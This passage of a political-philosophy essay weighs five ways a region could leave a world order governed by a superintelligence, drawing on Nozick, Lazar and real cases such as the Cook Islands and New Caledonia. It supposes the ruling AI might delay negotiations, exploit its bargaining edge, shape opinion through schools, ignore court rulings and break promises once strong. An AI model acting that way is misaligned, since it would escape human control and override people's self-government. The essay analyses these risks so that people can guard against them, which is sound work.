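- It runs an army, paid for by the communities, that stops them from invading one another.
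- It stops harm that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions that threaten other islands.
- It keeps out media that a community does not want.
- It gives anyone who asks a free journey out, and destroys any city that tries to hold them.
- It sets strict laws on raising children, and teaches every child about the other communities.
- It taxes people who use a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

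Alexander writes that UniGov does "very very little", but the last three tasks would take it into every family.

In the invented region, this arrangement suits the 600,000 who want to stay under the superintelligence. They keep its protection and can move if their neighbours' rules become unbearable. The 1.4 million who voted to leave can change almost anything else about their lives, but they remain under the superintelligence because it rules every community they could join.

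Nozick wanted the framework to be permanently voluntary. This rules out a community that holds its members by force, but it does not obviously rule out one that leaves the central authority and still lets its own members leave. A central authority that refused to let such a community go would need a further reason, such as the danger of weapons.

### Children, roots and the power of the centre

Nozick admitted that children were a difficult problem for his framework. They need to know what other ways of life exist, but their parents may not want them to hear about, for example, a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that children from isolated communities may be unprepared to live anywhere else. Alexander's compulsory class would tell them about other communities but would not teach them a trade.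 If a superintelligence ruled, the class would also put it in charge of teaching children whose parents had voted against it. Teachers from other communities could give the class instead.

Moving is also hard on people. Nozick said that "don't join" is a better answer to an unhappy person than "leave", because someone who has lived in a community all their life has friends and roots there. He suggested that people joining a community could demand a contract that would compensate them if its rules changed. Such contracts would help the founders more than anyone born there. Alexander concedes that few Americans move between states for political reasons, even though they can easily move among fifty states with different laws. A superintelligence could pay for the move and a new house, but it could not bring along a shopkeeper's customers or a widow's friends.

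Social pressure can stop people from leaving a group even when nobody breaks the law. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical racist association that also shuns any white person who refuses to go along with it. Each member only exercises the freedom to choose companions, but together they can make leaving impractical for some people.

The power of the central authority may be the most serious problem. Nozick left how to control it to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that his minimal state is a monopoly without competitors, and that he mentions no constitutional limits on it. That literature could fill the gap for a human government, but much of it relies on officials who can refuse orders and voters who can dismiss their rulers, and a superintelligence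 might not need either group.

### Why being free to go is not consent

Even if moving were cheap, people's freedom to move would not give the ruler a right to govern those who stayed. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues this about online platforms, whose defenders say that unhappy users can go elsewhere. Lazar gives three reasons:

- A person's consent carries little weight if other people's choices will leave that person in the same position either way.
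- Staying implies consent only if there is a reasonable alternative. A choice between two awful governments gives authority to neither.
- A ruler who tells people to take it or leave it does not treat them as equals, and they have no part in deciding how they live together.

Lazar thinks a better test is whether people can resist their rulers without great personal sacrifice. If they can but choose not to, that is some evidence that they accept the government. The test would be hard to apply to a superintelligence. Lazar imagines a digital world called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made it impossible to break the rules, so obedience there is no evidence of what people think. If the superintelligence controlled the region's payments, vehicles and locks, years without resistance before the vote would be similarly poor evidence of consent.

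The human right to leave a country is meant to let people escape their government as well as their neighbours. Article 12 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict this right only on limited grounds, such as national security or the rights of others. In 1999 the Human Rights Committee added that the right includes choosing a destination.

A world ruler could claim to respect Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to leave any country, by calling every community a country. A dissident could then move a thousand miles and still live under the government she opposed. If one region became independent and admitted newcomers, people everywhere could again use the right to get out from under that government.

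### Free association and the Cook Islands

Free association would give the region's majority much more of what it voted for. A people in free association governs itself, leaves some functions to another power, and can revise the relationship later. UN General Assembly Resolution 1541 also requires the arrangement to respect the people's individuality and culture, and allows the two governments to consult each other where its terms require it.

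The Cook Islands, a Pacific country of roughly 15,000 people, has been in free association with New Zealand since 1965. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Declaration on Defence and Security between New Zealand and the Cook Islands* (2026) confirms that Cook Islanders are New Zealand citizens. The islands make their own laws, while New Zealand has responsibilities for defence and foreign affairs. Ending the association requires a two-thirds majority both in the islands' parliament and in a referendum. The region's 70 per cent would meet the two-thirds threshold.

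A recent dispute with New Zealand tested how much freedom this arrangement leaves the Cook Islands. It began in late 2024 over the islands' shipping registry and a now-abandoned plan for a separate passport, according to PINA's *Cook Islands and New Zealand sign defence and security pact* (2026). Newsday reports that in February 2025 Prime Minister Mark Brown signed a partnership with China in Beijing without first showing New Zealand the text. New Zealand then paused part of its funding. Its foreign minister, Winston Peters, said this was because the two governments had "no shared understanding" of their relationship, according to 1News' *China out, NZ back in as new deal struck with Cook Islands* (2026).

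The governments settled the dispute in April 2026. The Cook Islands promised to treat New Zealand as its preferred partner on defence and security, and gave New Zealand's armed forces access to its land, airspace and waters. Funding of NZ$29.8 million resumed. The Cook Islands Office of the Prime Minister's *Cook Islands and New Zealand sign Declaration on Defence and Security* (2026) states that the declaration is not legally binding and does not alter the constitutional arrangements.

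Throughout the dispute, the islanders kept their legal right to end the association, but New Zealand could put pressure on them by withholding money. New Zealand had a fair case, since a country that shares its citizenship and helps pay for public services has an interest in its partner's security agreements. Still, the region should expect similar pressure from a superintelligence that supplied its medicine. Unlike the Cook Islands, which could talk to China, the region would have nobody else to approach. It would need a guarantee that the ruler would not interrupt the supply during a quarrel.

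Shared citizenship is a good model for the region's minority. The 600,000 could remain members of the world order while living at home, with a right to its medicine and to a home elsewhere if they wanted one. They would still share a local government with their neighbours, so those who stayed in the region would live under laws made mainly by people who had voted to leave the world order.

Open movement can also empty a small country. Many more Cook Islanders now live in New Zealand than in the islands. If the region's young people left for better medicine and easier lives, its self-government could end without anyone abolishing it. The ruler would have done nothing wrong, but the older people who had voted for independence might find the loss hard to accept.

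### Whether the ruler could keep only a weapons ban

Palau, a Pacific country, left its defence to the United States under a compact of free association that its voters approved. It became independent in October 1994 and joined the UN that December, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship and decolonization*. A people can therefore give up control of its defence and still have its own state.

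A superintelligence could go further and keep only a ban on weapons capable of killing millions, which would deal with the strongest reason for denying exit. The ban would have to be permanent, so the region would have free association with one fixed exception. That seems reasonable, because the region has no good claim to weapons that endanger everyone else.

Limiting the ban would be harder. A laboratory that develops vaccines may also be able to make a plague, and a computer that runs a hospital may help someone build a rival superintelligence. If the ruler alone decided what was dangerous, the ban could expand until it covered most of the region's medicine and industry. A fixed list would soon be out of date. The ruler and the region could instead let scientists from other communities decide what to add, with each addition expiring after ten years unless they renewed it.

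If the ruler could enforce only a weapons ban, it would also have no authority to help people whom the region's new government imprisoned for wanting to stay in the world order. The ruler should therefore keep a second function, guaranteeing that individuals can leave the region, which it could do through offices like UniGov's embassies. Both functions would let the ruler intervene in the region, and a ruler strong enough to enforce them could also do much more than the agreement allowed. The agreement would make such abuse easier to recognise but could not prevent it.

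### Negotiating with something cleverer than you

If the region wanted to leave altogether, it could ask for the Canadian rule, under which a clear vote to leave obliges both sides to negotiate. A 70 per cent vote on a plain question would count as clear by almost any standard. The region could then leave, but only on terms that both it and the ruler accepted.

Negotiation could serve the minority well because the terms can vary with where people live. The port might remain in the world order, with the rest of the region guaranteed use of its docks. The 350,000 who live elsewhere could have shared citizenship, or money to move. But they would need their own representatives in the talks, because the region's government and the ruler would each claim to speak for them, and either might give up their interests to get something else.

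Talks could fail because the ruler delayed them, and there would be no foreign governments to hold the delay against it. The negotiators would also be badly matched. If a superintelligence could work out the worst terms the region would accept, it would have little reason to offer better ones. The even split in the earlier bargaining example assumed that neither side had such an advantage.

A deadline would stop the ruler from delaying indefinitely. Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a member that gives notice leaves after two years even without an agreement, unless everyone agrees to extend the talks. Britain gave notice in March 2017 but did not leave until January 2020, because it asked for extensions to avoid leaving without an agreement, which would have hurt it more than the EU. The region would be in a much weaker position than Britain if its hospitals depended on the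 ruler, so it would also need acceptable default terms, fixed before any people had asked to leave. These might include ten more years of medicine, inspections for weapons only, and the port's right to remain.

### Exit as a last resort, with a judge

The ruler might allow exit only to a people it had gravely wronged, as supporters of remedial secession propose, and let an independent court decide. The region would lose its case, because the ruler has treated everyone well and the majority's only complaint is that it does not want to live under this ruler. The minority of 600,000 would keep their homes and their membership, but the majority of 1.4 million would have no remedy unless the ruler gravely wronged them.

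As in the bargaining example, this limited right to leave can improve the region's terms even if the region never uses it. A ruler that needed nothing from the region would have less reason to respond to the threat of its leaving. But if the ruler wanted to keep its subjects, it would have to treat them well enough that no court would release them.

The difficulty is making the court independent. The peoples could choose its judges by lot, pay for it themselves, and give it its own investigators and archives. Even so, the judges might be unable to assess some of the most important complaints, such as a claim that the ruler had spent thirty years shaping a people's opinions through its schools. To assess these, they would probably need AI systems that the ruler had not built and could not alter.

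The court would also need some way to make the ruler obey. If it could force the ruler to release a people, the ruler would no longer be the highest authority in the world. Otherwise, its judgments would take effect only if the ruler chose to follow them. Engineers could try to build the superintelligence to always accept the court's decisions, but nobody could be sure they had succeeded until the court ruled against it.

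The court could gather some evidence by hearing small cases every year, such as disputes over taxes or land. A ruler that had lost fifty of these and complied each time would deserve more trust than one that had never lost. But it might still refuse to comply with a judgment that would remove two million people from its rule.

### Voting again every twenty years

Finally, each people could vote at fixed intervals, perhaps every twenty years, on whether to remain. A people could leave without a grievance or the ruler's agreement, so the region's 70 per cent vote would be enough. The main attraction is that no generation could bind its grandchildren. Nozick similarly noticed that if everyone used their freedom to contract out of his framework, it would start working again when the next generation came of age.

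An agreement of 1998 gave New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, a limited chance to leave France by allowing up to three votes on independence. Voters rejected independence by 56.7 per cent in 2018 and by 53.3 per cent in 2020. Leaders of the Indigenous Kanak people asked France to postpone the third vote, in December 2021, because their communities were mourning people who had died of Covid-19. France refused and most Kanaks stayed away, so 96.5 per cent voted against independence on a turnout of about 44 per cent. Supporters of independence did not accept the result.

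A central authority that controls the date of a vote can affect what the result means. A superintelligence could choose a month when it expected people to be content, or announce a new cure the week before. Fixed dates and a locally kept electoral register would prevent the simplest abuses, but they would not stop the ruler from shaping opinion during the twenty years between votes, or from taking over so much local administration that leaving became impractical.

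Repeated votes also favour leaving if a people cannot return, because those who want to stay must win every time. If each vote independently has a one in ten chance of favouring exit, the chance that the people will leave within ten votes is about 65 per cent. Letting a people rejoin or requiring a second vote five years after the first would reduce this problem.

The region could govern itself during those five years as a trial. Voters would learn what they were giving up, and officials would find out whether they could run a state. People who wanted to stay in the world order would have time to see how their neighbours treated them before deciding whether to move. But they would face a good deal of uncertainty so that everyone else could be free to choose. A shopkeeper in the port considering a thirty-year loan would not know which government or currency she would have when she repaid it.

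### The five compared

| Arrangement | What the region gets | What it protects best | Main risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual exit only | Its own laws under the same ruler | People who dislike their own community | A bad ruler that nobody can escape |
| Free association | Self-government with a permanent weapons ban | Self-government and the safety of other communities | The ruler uses supplies or inspections to regain control |
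| Negotiated exit | Independence if both sides agree | Local minorities and shared interests | The ruler delays, or gets terms that leave the region dependent |
| Last-resort exit | Nothing unless the ruler gravely wrongs it | Peoples whose ruler turns against them | The court cannot discover the truth or enforce its judgment |
| Periodic vote | Independence | Each generation's freedom to choose | The ruler shapes opinion between votes, or a departing people builds weapons |

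Free association looks best for this region. It gives the majority nearly everything it voted for and still lets the ruler prevent the disaster that best justifies its power. It would work better with a guarantee that individuals can leave the region and a regular vote on whether to continue the association. A court would add little for a region already governing itself, but it could matter a great deal to peoples that never wanted to leave and were later badly treated.

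All five arrangements depend on the superintelligence keeping its promises once it is strong enough to break them. Before it takes power, peoples still have their own armies, allies and working governments, so they can refuse to join. They would be wise to settle the terms of exit, and test as many as they can, while they can still refuse.
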